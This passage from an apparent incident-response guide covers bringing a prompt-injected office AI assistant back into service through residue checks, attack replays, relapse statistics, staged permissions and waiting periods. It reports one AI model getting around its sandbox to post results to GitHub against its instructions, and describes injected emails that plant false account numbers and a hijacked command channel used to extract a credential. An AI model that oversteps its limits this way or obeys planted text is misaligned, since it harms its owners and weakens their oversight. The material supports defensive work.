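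Those cases ran on local test services, with no language model choosing the steps. ARGUS also protects only actions that pass through its gate. If the office assistant can reach the bank by another route, such as a browser with a saved login, the conditions won't apply.

For the office owner, checks just before each payment would guard against both a missing tool and an outdated checkpoint. The payment tool could require that the account number matches the corrected supplier list, that the bank has no record of an earlier payment for the same invoice, and that the owner's approval covers this invoice and hasn't been used for another payment. If the tool can't complete one of these checks, it should refuse to pay. Tuesday's invoice would fail the second check, regardless of its status in the restored list.

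### Before restored state is allowed to act

Protected backups and selective replay can remove a poisoned note, and compensating actions can offset some of the damage, but neither brings the assistant's old records into line with the present. Before reconnecting any tool that can change something, the owner should:

1. Write down the time of the checkpoint and what it leaves out, including files, memory, running programs and outside services.
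2. Make sure that the conversation, memory and files come from the same moment, or bring them into line by hand.
3. Compare every unfinished task with the records of the bank, the mail service and the other services, and mark as done whatever has already happened.
4. Add the ledger's corrections, so that the assistant neither repeats Tuesday's payment nor counts Monday's fraudulent one as settling a real debt.
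5. Cancel saved approvals and credentials, and issue new ones only for work that is still outstanding.
6. Repeat any test or security scan whose result the assistant would otherwise carry over from the old state.
7. Replace words such as "today" and "current" in saved plans with dates, names and account numbers.
8. Switch off each protective tool in turn, with test data in place of real payments, and confirm that the action it protects stops too.

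## Deciding when the agent may resume work

Once the restored records agree with those of the bank and the mail service, the owner has to decide whether the office assistant can have its permissions back. "Is it safe again?" is hard to answer because it combines three questions:

- Is the residue gone, so that nothing the attacker left behind can still influence the assistant?
- Is the way in closed, so that another email like Monday's would fail?
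- Is the remaining risk acceptable for the permissions the assistant would get?

Removing what an attack left behind doesn't prevent the same attack from working again. Suppose an attacker's email tricked an assistant into saving a false account number for a supplier. If the owner wipes the assistant's memory, enters the correct number and reconnects the same model to the same tools, the same email can hijack it again. A newer model might have the opposite problem. It could ignore the email every time and still pay the attacker, because an old note gives it the false account number.

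NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), general guidance from the US standards agency, explains that ending an incident may require removing both the intruder's means of staying in the system and the entry points. It recommends fixing the root causes before a restored system goes back into production. For ordinary software, this often means installing a patch. No patch fixes prompt injection, so the owner can only block particular routes and limit the harm a successful attack could do, and some risk always remains.

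### Checking for residue

The owner's evidence comes from the revocation, the ledger and the agent's stored state.

Revocation is complete when every listed service has the verdict "quiescent". The owner can eventually restart the assistant despite an "indeterminate" verdict, but should restrict what it may do. For example, if the second agent's operator never replies, the owner can restart the assistant but block it from exchanging tasks or messages with that agent.

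The ledger is closed when every entry has a finding and an outcome, even if the outcome is that the owner accepts the loss. The owner shouldn't write off an uncertain entry just because the amount is small. An unexplained 30-euro payment might come from a poisoned note that nobody has found.

To check the stored state, the owner needs a trusted baseline, such as Sunday's backup, and an explanation for every difference from it. Requiring an exact match is too strict for an agent that updates its memory every day. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from Wybe Labs for governing robots, defines the approved baseline as a region instead of a single point. A system complies while its state lies inside the region or within an agreed distance of it. For the office assistant, the region could include any new client note that traces back to a genuine email, but no change to the assistant's payment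 rules, skills or scheduled jobs. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody can measure the distance directly as one number. For the owner's purpose, a list of unexplained differences is enough.

These checks can still miss something. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, points out that one success proves an attack works, but a claim of recovery has to cover every later situation in which the attacker's text could take effect. An agent may also get the same test score whether the owner has repaired the cause or a filter has merely stopped one action. The survey found little evidence on whether repaired agents stay clean once they start updating their own state again.

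### Replaying the original attack

To check whether the vulnerability has been fixed, a tester can send Monday's email to a test copy of the assistant. The copy needs the same model, instructions and tool descriptions as the assistant that will return to work, but its mail service and bank should be simulated. The tester should judge the copy by the actions it attempts, such as requesting a forwarding rule, because its final reply may look innocent.

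The tester should also run the old configuration. If it follows the email's instructions in 30 of 100 runs and the new one never does, the owner's changes probably explain the improvement. If the old configuration also ignores the instructions every time, the test isn't reproducing Monday's conditions, and the new configuration's clean record is very weak evidence that the changes worked. For example, the email may have worked only because the assistant had already read an earlier message in the same thread.

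A repair may block only the exact wording of the original attack, so the test needs to include variants, such as the same instruction in another language, in an attached invoice, in a calendar invitation or during a different task. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends trying to reproduce the attack, as well as running penetration tests and exercises in which testers play the attacker.

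Testing against a fixed list of attack variants will probably make the assistant look safer than it is. Nasr and colleagues found that defences can hold against fixed attacks but fail against an adaptive search, so the tester should revise the attacks that fail and try them again.

Eide and Holt add a useful rule that any failure confirmed in operation becomes a mandatory test case when the system is up for recertification, even though the system then gets a new baseline. Monday's email should stay in the assistant's test set permanently, and the owner should rerun it after any change to the model, instructions or tools.

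The tests should also include ordinary work. Meghnagi and colleagues warn that hardening a prompt, adding a filter or upgrading the model can alter behaviour in seemingly unrelated areas. An assistant that now treats every emailed request as suspect might ignore a client who really wants to move a meeting.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the new configuration resists the attack in all 300 runs. Let *p* be the true probability of a relapse in one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no relapse in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* for which this chance is only 5 per cent:

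(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. With 300 clean runs the bound is 1 per cent, and with 3,000 it is 0.1 per cent. The approximation is rough for small numbers of runs. It gives 30 per cent for 10 clean runs, while the exact figure is 26 per cent.

If the relapse rate were 1 per cent or more, at most about one test series in 20 would come out clean, but a clean series doesn't establish the actual rate. Whether 1 per cent is low enough depends on how many attacks arrive. If the assistant receives one malicious email a week and each has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one hijack within a year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41 per cent.

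The runs are often less independent than they look. If a tester sends 30 variants ten times each and the outcome depends mostly on the wording, the ten repeats of each variant add little evidence. The 300 runs are then worth closer to 30, for which the bound is about 10 per cent.

Repeating a failed series of runs until one comes out clean is misleading. If the agent's true relapse rate is 1 per cent per run, a series of 300 runs has about a 5 per cent chance of showing no relapses, but the chance that at least one of ten such series will show none is about 40 per cent. After a relapse, the owner should find the cause, change something and restart the count from zero. The record of the failed series should stay with the results.

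### Triggers that the tests never contain

The 3/*n* bound applies only to situations like those in the tests. A dormant instruction has no effect until its trigger appears. If a stored note contains an instruction to use a new account for one supplier's invoices, and no test includes an invoice from that supplier, every run will be clean whether or not the note is still there, even if the number of runs is raised from 300 to 300,000.

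Testing on a random sample of real work can easily miss a rare trigger. If that supplier's invoice makes up one task in 1,000, a sample of 300 tasks has only about a 26 per cent chance of including it. The owner would probably see 300 clean runs and conclude that the relapse rate is below 1 per cent. That would be correct, since the rate is 0.1 per cent, but the assistant would still pay the attacker every time that invoice came up.

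In Leong's experiments, GPT-5.4 leaked no data in 40 drafting runs, which would have put the upper bound on its leak rate at about 7 per cent. But it leaked data every time once a follow-up task told it to send a message.

A trigger could also be a date, a sender, an amount of money or a word the attacker chose. The tester can look for the simpler triggers by including every supplier and every kind of task in the test, running each scheduled job once, and moving the test copy's clock forward. But nobody can try every combination of conditions an attacker might have picked.

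Inspection avoids this weakness, because someone who reads all the assistant's notes can find the instruction about the supplier whether or not an invoice has arrived. A full wipe removes the instruction without anyone having to find it. The owner should therefore rely on inspection or replacement to deal with residue, and use replay mainly to test whether the attacker's way in is closed. Clean test runs are no substitute if the owner can neither inspect nor replace some part of the assistant's state.

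### Returning permissions in stages

Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on what the assistant can do. If it receives one malicious email a week and 1 per cent of them succeed, the owner should expect about one hijack every two years. At 4,800 euros per hijack, the expected loss is about 2,500 euros a year, but a payment tool that limits the loss to 200 euros per hijack reduces this to about 100 euros a year. The same test results can therefore justify some permissions and not others. These figures leave out the harm from leaked information, which is harder to price.

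In staged resumption, the owner returns permissions step by step, and each step depends on evidence from the previous one. This limits the damage the agent can do while the evidence is still weak. Real work also includes situations that nobody thought to test.

The assistant should get new, narrower credentials instead of its old ones. *HALO* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) applies a strict version of this idea to individual actions. HALO is a program that rechecks each action just before it takes effect, because conditions may have changed since the agent proposed it. Once HALO has blocked an action, nobody can revive it under the old authorization. A replacement needs current information and a new single-use token, and must pass every check again. Park and colleagues call this "fresh readmission". Cancelling the approvals saved in Monday's checkpoint follows the same rule.

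Here is an example schedule for the office assistant. A firm with more at stake would want larger numbers.

| Stage | What the assistant may do | Evidence needed to enter | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | Read and summarise mail, calendar and files | Residue checks finished; 300 clean replays on a test copy | It follows an injection: suspend it |
| Proposals | Draft replies and payments for a person to confirm | 50 harmless test injections mixed into real mail, none followed | A proposal traces back to hostile text: reading only |
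| Low-value actions | Reply to known clients; pay listed suppliers up to 200 euros | 100 proposals checked against source documents, none influenced by hostile text | It tries to pay an unlisted account: proposals, until someone explains why |
| Full work | Its regular duties, within permanent limits | Every kind of task has come up at least once | Any confirmed injected action: suspend it and investigate |

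"Reading only" has to exclude every way of sending information out, including web page fetches. It should also exclude writing to memory, because otherwise the assistant could read a new injection at this stage, store it and act on it weeks later, when it can make payments again. When the assistant is first allowed to write to memory, a person should review what it stores, because the earlier clean runs were done with memory writes turned off.

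At the proposal stage, the person confirming a payment should compare it with the invoice and the contract, and not rely on the assistant's explanation. In announcing its Top 10 for agentic applications, OWASP (2025), a software security foundation, describes cases where polished explanations misled people into approving harmful actions. The person also has to confirm the payment through a channel that the outsider doesn't control. If the owner confirms payments by replying to an email, an outsider who has taken over the mailbox can confirm them too.

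Good results with small payments are weak evidence that the agent will handle large ones safely. A dormant instruction that applies only to payments above 1,000 euros would have no effect during the low-value stage. Chen and colleagues make the related point that when an agent learns from experience, a change that worked well in one setting isn't thereby authorized for wider use. The payment tool should therefore keep its own limits and its list of approved accounts even after the assistant returns to full work.

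#### When to take permissions away again

Reducing the agent's permissions should be easier than increasing them. Eide and Holt propose that a confirmed breach of a threshold should reduce a system's authority automatically, while any increase should need a person's review. An unnecessary restriction is inconvenient but easy to lift, whereas the harm from giving too much authority may be permanent. Even a long run of good results only makes the system eligible for review, because an apparent improvement can also mean that the work has become easier or that nobody is measuring the part that has got worse.

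They also separate hard limits from odd readings. If a robot exceeds a force limit, the response is immediate. A single poor score is quarantined until someone repeats the observation or rules out a measurement error, because a faulty sensor is bound to produce one eventually. For the office assistant, an attempt to pay an unlisted account should count as a hard limit, while a strangely worded draft is only a reason to look more closely.

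Receiving a malicious email shouldn't count against the agent unless it follows the email's instructions. Otherwise, anyone could stop the agent from working by sending it one. Eide and Holt raise the same concern about monitoring in general, since someone who can fake a warning can force a system to stop.

Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can also cause harm. For example, a robot could lose its authorization while moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair, or an office assistant might lose its permissions halfway through paying the month's salaries. The owner should decide beforehand who would finish the job and, if the agent is stopped, give that person a list of the payments the bank has already accepted.

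### How published schemes handle the return

Published guidance gives more detail on stopping a system than on restarting it. The schemes that do cover a return differ in what they return to use:

| Scheme | What returns | Conditions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Any computer system | Clean backups, root causes fixed, restoration verified | The organisation, with the system's owners |
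| Coalition for Secure AI | An AI system | Attack reproduction tests, gradual restoration, extra monitoring | Leadership, at key stages |
| ARC-2 | A robot that has lost some or all of its authority | Supervised work, audit, renewed certification | Human reviewers |
| HALO | One blocked action | Current information, new authorization, repeated checks | A gate separate from the recovery program |

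NIST also recommends restoring essential services in the right order, monitoring them afterwards and using set criteria to declare recovery complete. Such criteria are useful for the office owner, who might otherwise keep the assistant on trial indefinitely or gradually return it to normal use without deciding to. But NIST doesn't mention AI agents in its recovery recommendations, so it doesn't specify what evidence would be enough for a system that may respond differently to the same email each time.

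The Coalition for Secure AI comes closest to addressing when an agent may resume work. Its framework calls for verification criteria and approvals during a phased restoration. But its sample playbooks, which are written for software to run, don't include these steps or any other way to bring an agent back. The prompt injection playbook may suspend a session or take an agent offline, then alerts the security team, logs the incident and ends. The memory injection playbook also removes or relabels malicious entries, but it too ends with logging.

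Having no way to reinstate a suspended agent can also weaken the response to the next incident. Eide and Holt argue that operators who expect every suspension to be permanent have a reason to avoid detection instead of fixing the problem. An employee who depends on the assistant might keep quiet about a strange payment proposal for the same reason.

ARC-2's recovery pathway has four steps. First, the system plans its actions and a person confirms every consequential one. It then works under full supervision for a set period and range of tasks. The third step is a formal audit of what caused the incident and whether the repairs worked. Finally, the system goes through revalidation, which means complete recertification if it had lost its authorization altogether.

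A hijacked agent should be audited before it does supervised work. In ARC-2's order, the assistant would read real mail and propose real payments before anyone had established what was in its memory. That order may suit a robot whose performance has drifted, because supervised work can reveal the fault, but an attacker's instruction may stay dormant until supervision ends. Eide and Holt haven't tested any of this, and they call the lack of empirical validation the most important gap in their framework.

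HALO made the expected decision in all 96 admission test cases and passed all 20 tests of its protocol. In ten simulated drone sessions, it blocked every outdated route that the researchers tried and completed every recovery with a new route. But these tests concerned outdated information, not hostile instructions. HALO also depends on its sources of current information being correct, so if the false account number were still in the firm's supplier list, a new request to pay the attacker could pass every check.

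OWASP's Top 10 lists risks, so it is more useful for deciding what to test and watch than when to restart. One entry covers memory poisoning that changed an agent's behaviour long after the first interaction, which is a good reason to keep monitoring the assistant after it returns to full work.

### Who should sign off

The assistant shouldn't help decide whether it may resume work, just as it shouldn't help clean its own memory. A note left in its memory might cause it to report that the clean-up is complete. Even with a clean memory, it can't report a weakness it has never noticed. A different AI model can help grade test runs, but a person should check the most important ones.

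HALO similarly allows the program that repairs a blocked action to prepare a replacement but not to authorize it. This suggests that whoever cleaned the office assistant's memory shouldn't be the only person to approve its restart, since someone who overlooked a note will probably overlook it again when checking the work.

In larger organisations, it may be unclear who has the authority to restart the agent. The Coalition for Secure AI's sample table of responsibilities makes an engineer responsible, and an incident commander accountable, for taking a model offline, but it has no row for putting the model back into service. Meghnagi and colleagues count at least four owners of an AI incident: the security team, the AI platform team, the application's owner, and the privacy or legal office. They worry that nobody will respond if the roles are unclear. Unclear roles could also lead any of the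 four to restart the agent without asking the others.

The decision has a technical part and a business part, and different people can sign off on each. A technician can confirm that the revocation is complete, someone has explained every change to the stored state, and the replays were clean. The person who would bear the loss should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the office case, the owner would decide, and the firm's outside IT provider could check the evidence. They should sign separately for each stage and write down which permissions they are granting, on what evidence, and what would make them withdraw those permissions.

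### OpenAI's restored access

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods, then later restored limited access. The model had overstepped its limits without being hijacked by an outsider. In one case, it was instructed to post its results only to Slack, but the public project it was working on asked participants to post theirs to GitHub. The model followed the project's instructions and got around its sandbox's restrictions to do so. Although nobody had planted those instructions as an attack, the model put them ahead of its user's, as happens in a prompt injection.

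Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had seen and trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks. It added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of single actions and can pause the session. It also gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. Several weeks after restoring limited internal access, the company reported seeing no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

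This is close to the sequence an office owner would follow, and starting with limited access was sensible. But the published account omits the number of replays and missed actions, so a reader can't calculate a bound. OpenAI also notes that the model didn't necessarily attempt the same action in every replay, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. A replay tests the safeguards only if the model attempts something wrong.

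One of the missed actions also casts doubt on how OpenAI rated severity. The model issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop on that machine. The command timed out and did no harm, but it could have done damage if it had run. When replaying a hijack, the tester should rate each attempt by what it would have done if it had succeeded. Payments in a simulated bank are always harmless, so a rating based on outcomes would miss every dangerous one the agent tried to make.

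The clean record after the restart depends on how much the monitoring could detect. OpenAI published its account on 20 July, one day before it identified its own test agents as the intruders at Hugging Face. That separate episode shows that an operator can fail to notice misbehaviour for days. OpenAI started with deliberately cautious safeguards and has been adjusting them to interrupt users less often. An owner who relaxes a safeguard should rerun the replays, because the earlier results apply only to the stricter version.

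### The office assistant's return

Before any test of the office assistant, the owner might restrict the payment tool to account numbers from the corrected supplier list and block the assistant from creating forwarding rules or sharing folders outside the firm. The owner would also confirm that nobody else controls the mailbox or phone used to command the assistant.

The IT provider then sends Monday's email to two test copies of the agent, one with the old configuration and one with the new. The old one follows the email's instructions in 22 of 100 runs. The new one can't pay the attacker or forward any mail, but in 3 of 100 runs it still tries to store the false supplier note. The limits have reduced the harm, but the email can still hijack the agent. The owner switches to a newer model, and the IT provider starts the count again. The agent follows no injected instructions in 300 runs,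 which include variants of the email and at least one invoice from every supplier.

The second agent's operator still hasn't replied. The owner accepts this for the time being, blocks all contact between the two agents and gives the assistant a new credential that can only read. The provider mixes 50 harmless test injections into the incoming mail, and the assistant follows none of them. (Whether the owner should also have imposed a fixed waiting period before this stage is a separate question.)

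At the proposal stage, the assistant's sixty-first proposal is to pay a second supplier at an account nobody recognises. The owner refuses it and returns the assistant to reading only. The account number comes from a spreadsheet the assistant wrote on Tuesday and saved among the firm's ordinary files, which the memory clean-up didn't cover. The IT provider corrects the spreadsheet, checks every other file the assistant changed after Monday at 09:00 and adds the findings to the ledger. When the assistant starts making proposals again, the count towards 100 restarts from zero.

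The assistant passes on the second attempt and moves on to small payments and replies to known clients. After two months, every regular task has come up at least once, including the quarterly invoices, and the owner approves full work. Payments above 500 euros and changes to a supplier's bank details still need a person. The assistant never regains permission to share folders outside the firm, because it needed this only twice in the past year and an employee can do it in a minute.

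## Whether to impose a waiting period first

The owner could keep the office assistant suspended for a fixed time, such as a week, before restoring even its permission to read. Several large providers delay important account changes by days or weeks, but those delays mostly solve a problem that the owner doesn't have.

### What a wait does in account recovery

A phone number or other sign-in verification method removed from a Microsoft account keeps working for another 30 days, and the owner can cancel the removal during that time, according to Microsoft's *What does "Scheduled for removal" mean?*. If someone replaces all the account's contact details at once, Microsoft restricts the account for 30 days and sends notifications to the old phone number or email address. The purpose is to protect and alert the owner in case an intruder made the change, according to Microsoft's *What does "Security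 info change is still pending" mean?*.

Apple makes people wait to regain access to their account if they have forgotten their password and can't prove their identity in another way. Apple's *If you forgot your password and can’t sign in* puts the wait at "several days or more". Signing in with the old password or using a device that is still signed in cancels the request. An owner who is using the account normally can therefore cancel a thief's request without knowing about it.

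A delay like this protects the owner only if the owner is around to object. Telegram, a messaging service, takes this into account when someone asks to delete an account but can't give its extra password. According to Telegram's *Account deletion*, the service delays the deletion by seven days if the account has been active in the past week and the password is more than seven days old. Otherwise, it deletes the account immediately. During the delay, the owner can cancel the deletion and log out whoever requested it by confirming the phone number.

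In the office case, nobody else claims the assistant and the owner already knows about the hijack. With no rival request to cancel, a waiting period can only provide time for other work.

Providers' habit of restricting some actions while leaving others available is more useful for an agent. During its 30-day restriction, Microsoft normally lets the user read mail and buy things from its store, but not change the password or update a credit card. (If the account had two-factor verification turned on, the user loses access to all of these services.)

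### What can happen while the agent is suspended

The main reason to wait is that the investigation takes time. Reading 600 tool calls takes about ten hours, the bank may need days to answer a recall request, and the second agent's operator still hasn't replied. An owner whose unanswered mail is piling up may be tempted to restart the agent before this work is finished, and a minimum wait fixed before any incident helps prevent that.

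A waiting period doesn't ensure that anyone reads the log. If nobody examines the assistant during a week's suspension, it returns with the same false notes, and the owner may trust it more because a week has passed. Requiring a second person to sign off on the checks protects better against haste.

A short wait is necessary for technical reasons. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found in tests of current agent frameworks that an action can still take effect after the framework has reported a cancellation or timeout. The tests involved no language model, so a better model wouldn't fix this. The owner should allow time for these late effects and for any copied credentials to expire, such as a mail token that may work until 16:00 on Wednesday. Both last minutes or hours, and the services' records show when the activity has stopped.

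A longer suspension can reveal jobs that nobody has found. While the assistant is off, any new action in its name must come from somewhere else, such as a forgotten scheduler or an outsider with a copied credential. If the weekly job has a second copy, it will probably run the following Monday, and it will be much easier to notice without the assistant's ordinary activity around it. This only works if somebody is watching the bank account and the mail log during the suspension.

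An owner learns nothing about the assistant's own memory by suspending the assistant. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, agents relapsed when they retrieved the malicious entry during a later task. So a note that takes effect only when a certain supplier's invoice arrives is as dangerous after a month's suspension as after an hour's.

*AgentCap* (2026) describes an authorization system in which an agent can't regain trust by being idle. Each agent has a trust score *t* between 0 and 1. With the default settings, a normal outcome raises the score to *t* + 0.01(1 − *t*) and an anomalous one lowers it to 0.7*t*. An agent that starts at 0.8 falls to 0.274 after three anomalies in a row, and the system then revokes all its permissions and confines it to a sandbox. By this formula, the agent would need 129 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8, and a month without work would leave its score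 at 0.274.

The owner can still gather evidence during a suspension by running tests on a copy of the assistant. This is a reason to keep the assistant off until the tests finish, but no longer. If they finish on Friday, waiting until the following Wednesday to restore it produces no further test results.

#### The cost of losing the service

The firm has no assistant during the waiting period, but it could use a replacement. *DynaTrust* (2026) describes a system for groups of cooperating agents that removes an agent when its trust score falls too low and starts a clean copy in the same role. In one example, a coding agent's score fell to 0.226 under sustained attack, below the threshold of 0.3. Its replacement's score reached about 0.95 within three turns.

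The office owner could set up a new assistant with no stored memory and read-only permissions, which would make a long examination of the old one less disruptive. However, a replacement running on the same model has the same weakness, and three good turns don't justify letting it make payments.

#### Forcing a shutdown on purpose

A compulsory wait can let an attacker do harm with little effort. If every suspected injection led to a week's suspension, one email a week could keep the assistant off permanently. *AgentCap* counts each request its gate refuses as an anomaly, so under the default settings, anyone who can provoke three refusals in a row could have an agent sandboxed. In the 23 configurations tested, sandboxing took between 1 and 10 anomalies.

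An agent can also lose access when no attacker is involved. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) found that frequent harmless operations in one context could raise an agent's risk score and cause wrongful refusals in an unrelated, high-value context. A later version of the protocol counts activity separately for each combination of agent, type of action and resource.

If the assistant is suspended only when it follows an injection, an attacker can't force a shutdown just by sending one. An attacker who hijacks the assistant can still force a shutdown, but by then the owner has a good reason to suspend it.

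### Calculating a worthwhile wait

How long to wait depends on what downtime costs and how quickly the examination finds residue. Let *T* be the number of hours before restart, *c* the cost of an hour's downtime, and *L* the loss if the agent restarts with residue still in place. Let *q*(*T*) be the chance that residue exists and is still undetected after *T* hours. The owner should choose the *T* that minimises

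*cT* + *L* · *q*(*T*).

The numbers below are invented. Suppose downtime costs 20 euros an hour and a relapse would cost 10,000 euros. The chance of undetected residue starts at 20 per cent and falls as the examination goes on:

*q*(*T*) = 0.2e^(−*T*/8).

After eight hours, about 37 per cent of the original chance remains. The two costs then add up as follows, in euros:

| Wait | Cost of downtime | Expected loss from residue | Total |
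|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 8 hours | 160 | 736 | 896 |
| 20 hours | 400 | 164 | 564 |
| 48 hours | 960 | 5 | 965 |
| 7 days | 3,360 | Almost 0 | 3,360 |

To find the minimum exactly, compare the cost of a little more waiting with the benefit. Downtime costs 20 euros an hour, while the expected loss falls at a rate of 10,000 × (0.2/8) × e^(−*T*/8), or 250e^(−*T*/8) euros an hour. The two are equal when e^(−*T*/8) = 0.08, so

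*T* = 8 ln 12.5 ≈ 20 hours.

With these numbers, waiting a week costs more in total than restarting immediately. A larger potential loss justifies a longer wait, but not in proportion. If *L* rose tenfold to 100,000 euros, the best wait would increase from about 20 hours to about 39.

If nobody is examining the agent, *q* stays at 0.2 and the total is 20*T* + 2,000, which is lowest when *T* is zero. Waiting then costs money without reducing the expected loss of 2,000 euros. Restarting the unexamined agent immediately still isn't safe, because the owner would face that same expected loss. The owner should start an examination, replace the agent's stored state or reduce what the agent can do.

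A very slow examination would also make the best wait zero. If the 8 in the formula were 100, the search would save at most 20 euros an hour, which is no more than the downtime costs.

The examination may also be unable to find some kinds of residue. Suppose a quarter of the original 20 per cent lies in places that nobody will search:

*q*(*T*) = 0.05 + 0.15e^(−*T*/8).

The best waiting period falls to about 18 hours. An expected loss of 500 euros remains however long the assistant stays off, because waiting does not remove a dormant instruction. Only a wider search, a full wipe or tighter limits on the agent can reduce that loss.

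Limiting what the agent can do makes *L* smaller. If a read-only assistant could cause at most 500 euros of damage, the formula would favour restoring read access immediately, even though the same numbers support a 20-hour wait for payments. This supports returning permissions in stages, provided that the assistant cannot send out what it reads.

By the same formula, a 20-hour suspension costs the firm 400 euros. An attacker who could trigger one every week would cost it 20,800 euros a year, more than twice the loss from a single relapse.

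Estimating *q* is the hardest part in practice. The IT provider could plant ten harmless false notes in a copy of the memory and count how many the examiner finds. Finding about six in eight hours would roughly match the example. But an attacker's notes may be better hidden than the planted ones, so the owner should treat the result as optimistic.

### When an attacker controls the command channel

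So far, nobody has disputed who owns the assistant. That changes if an attacker takes over the account the owner uses to give it orders.

The identity company Okta staged this situation with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can control through messaging apps. The agent had full access to a user's computer, and the attacker controlled the user's Telegram account (Kirk and Daly, 2026, *Phishing the agent*). In effect, the attacker became the agent's administrator and could delete its long-term memory, alter its notes or reset it.

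The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, was cautious at first about showing a credential in the chat. After a reset, it had no record of the earlier conversation, and the testers got the credential out through the chat. In IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws*, Kirk said the test illustrated the risk of a compromised remote communication channel. A single staged scenario can't show how often this would work.

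Two people may now claim to be the owner, so a waiting period again serves its original purpose of giving the true owner time to object. If someone asks to connect the assistant to a new phone or to restart it, the firm should hold the request and notify the contacts it had on file before the takeover. A notice sent through the compromised Telegram account would also reach the attacker, so the firm should use another route, such as telephoning the owner and messaging the accountant.

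The wait alone doesn't settle the dispute, because the attacker can object too. Under a rule like Apple's, an intruder with a signed-in device could cancel the true owner's request by using the device. Somebody has to check identities through a channel that neither claimant can control remotely. In a small office, the owner can visit the IT provider in person and end the wait that afternoon, but a company whose staff have never met may need several days.

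Telegram imposes some delays, but they protect the account more than the agent. Telegram's *Two-factor authentication* describes a seven-day wait after a logged-in user asks to reset a forgotten password, during which the user can cancel the reset. Telegram also refuses payments and transfers of channel ownership if the session or the password is less than 24 hours old. This 24-hour delay doesn't appear to cover ordinary messages, so an intruder could probably start giving an agent orders immediately. The owner needs a comparable delay in the agent's own tools.

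### Choosing which actions to delay

A waiting period can delay the wrong step. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) proposes a scheme for the tools that AI agents use to run mobile networks. Each tool has a trust score from 0 to 100 and a state that determines what it may do. The scheme also sets minimum dwell times, the shortest periods a tool must spend in one state before it can move to a lower one.

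| Change of state | Default minimum time | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted to monitored | None | Anomaly detected, score below 70 |
| Monitored to restricted (reading only) | 24 hours | Score below 50 |
| Restricted to revoked | 4 hours | Score below 20 |
| Revoked to restricted | None listed | Operator's approval, root cause addressed |
| Restricted to monitored | None listed | Operator's approval, score of at least 70 |
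| Monitored to trusted | 14 days without an anomaly | Score of at least 80 |

The 24-hour and 4-hour dwell times slow the loss of trust, so a fully trusted tool normally takes at least 28 hours to reach revocation. This gives operators time to respond and prevents a brief fault from disabling a useful tool. A hijacked agent, however, should lose trust quickly. A monitored tool can still act, so an office assistant under these rules could keep making payments for a day after someone detected the hijack. An operator can override the dwell times by changing the policy, but suspending a hijacked agent shouldn't require a policy change.

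The 14-day period during restoration is a better model for agents, because the tool works under closer monitoring and the operator can see what it does. But counting days isn't enough. One of the penalties in the score fades with time alone, so a tool that does nothing can regain part of its score. The office assistant's stages avoid this problem by counting proposals and kinds of task instead of days.

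After repeated revocations, the scheme doubles the observation period required before readmission, from 7 days to 14, 28 and finally 56. Longer periods make sense when a fault keeps returning, but an attacker who can cause the revocations could keep a tool out of full use for up to 56 days at a time.

Sharma and colleagues call their numbers illustrative and tested the scheme only in simulation. Each run of the main simulation covered 72 hours, too short for any tool to complete a 14-day clean period, so the results can't show whether 14 days is a good choice. In a separate check, about 32 per cent of the tools that the scheme restricted because of a dependency showed no observable degradation of their own. Long waiting periods would make such mistakes more harmful.

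#### Waiting for evidence instead of a date

A suspension can instead last until the owner has completed a list of checks. If the checks take six hours, the assistant can return then, but the suspension continues if the examiner finds another false note. This fits the formula better than a fixed date because the wait ends when the chance that traces of the attack remain undetected is low enough.

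*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) simulated a rule that cuts an agent's authority quickly when trust falls and restores it as evidence accumulates. Stricter evidence requirements lengthened the wait for recovery. The rule responded promptly to sudden drops in trust, but the quick restriction never took effect during a gradual decline, and the simulated agent kept too much authority for most of that time. The simulation used artificial data and no actual agent, so it doesn't show what requirements would suit an office.

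Waiting for evidence can also go on indefinitely when the evidence must come from someone else, such as the second agent's operator. The owner should set a date by which to decide what to do, even if no reply has come. Eide and Holt's warning that permanent suspensions encourage people to hide problems also applies to open-ended waits.

#### Delaying only valuable actions

After the restart, the owner can let the agent do most work immediately and delay only actions where a mistake would do serious harm. *Right to History* (2026) describes rules that hold specified types of action until a person approves them, while the agent continues with everything else. If a hold has a deadline and nobody responds by then, the system treats the action as rejected. Without this default, an attacker could get a payment through by waiting until the owner was asleep.

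*Kairos* (2026) also separates the agent's work from its effects on others. It holds an outgoing effect until the moment it would become irreversible, while the agent carries on provisionally. If the system later rejects the effect, it may have to discard some of the work that followed. This is efficient for an agent that usually follows its owner's wishes, since few of its actions will be rejected. It suits drafting a report better than a conversation with a client, where the agent can't continue until the client has received its message and replied.

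How long to hold an action depends on how quickly someone can stop it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives an example on a blockchain, a shared ledger that records transactions in successive blocks. An agent submits a $50,000 trade that can't go through until 64 blocks later. Its owner submits a revocation at block 5, which becomes final about 20 blocks later, well before the trade. If the owner had waited until block 50, the revocation would have become final at about block 70, too late to be sure of stopping the trade.

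The same reasoning applies to any delayed action. If *D* is the delay, *n* the time it takes the owner to notice and *r* the time it takes a cancellation to work, then the delay protects the owner only if

*D* > *n* + *r*.

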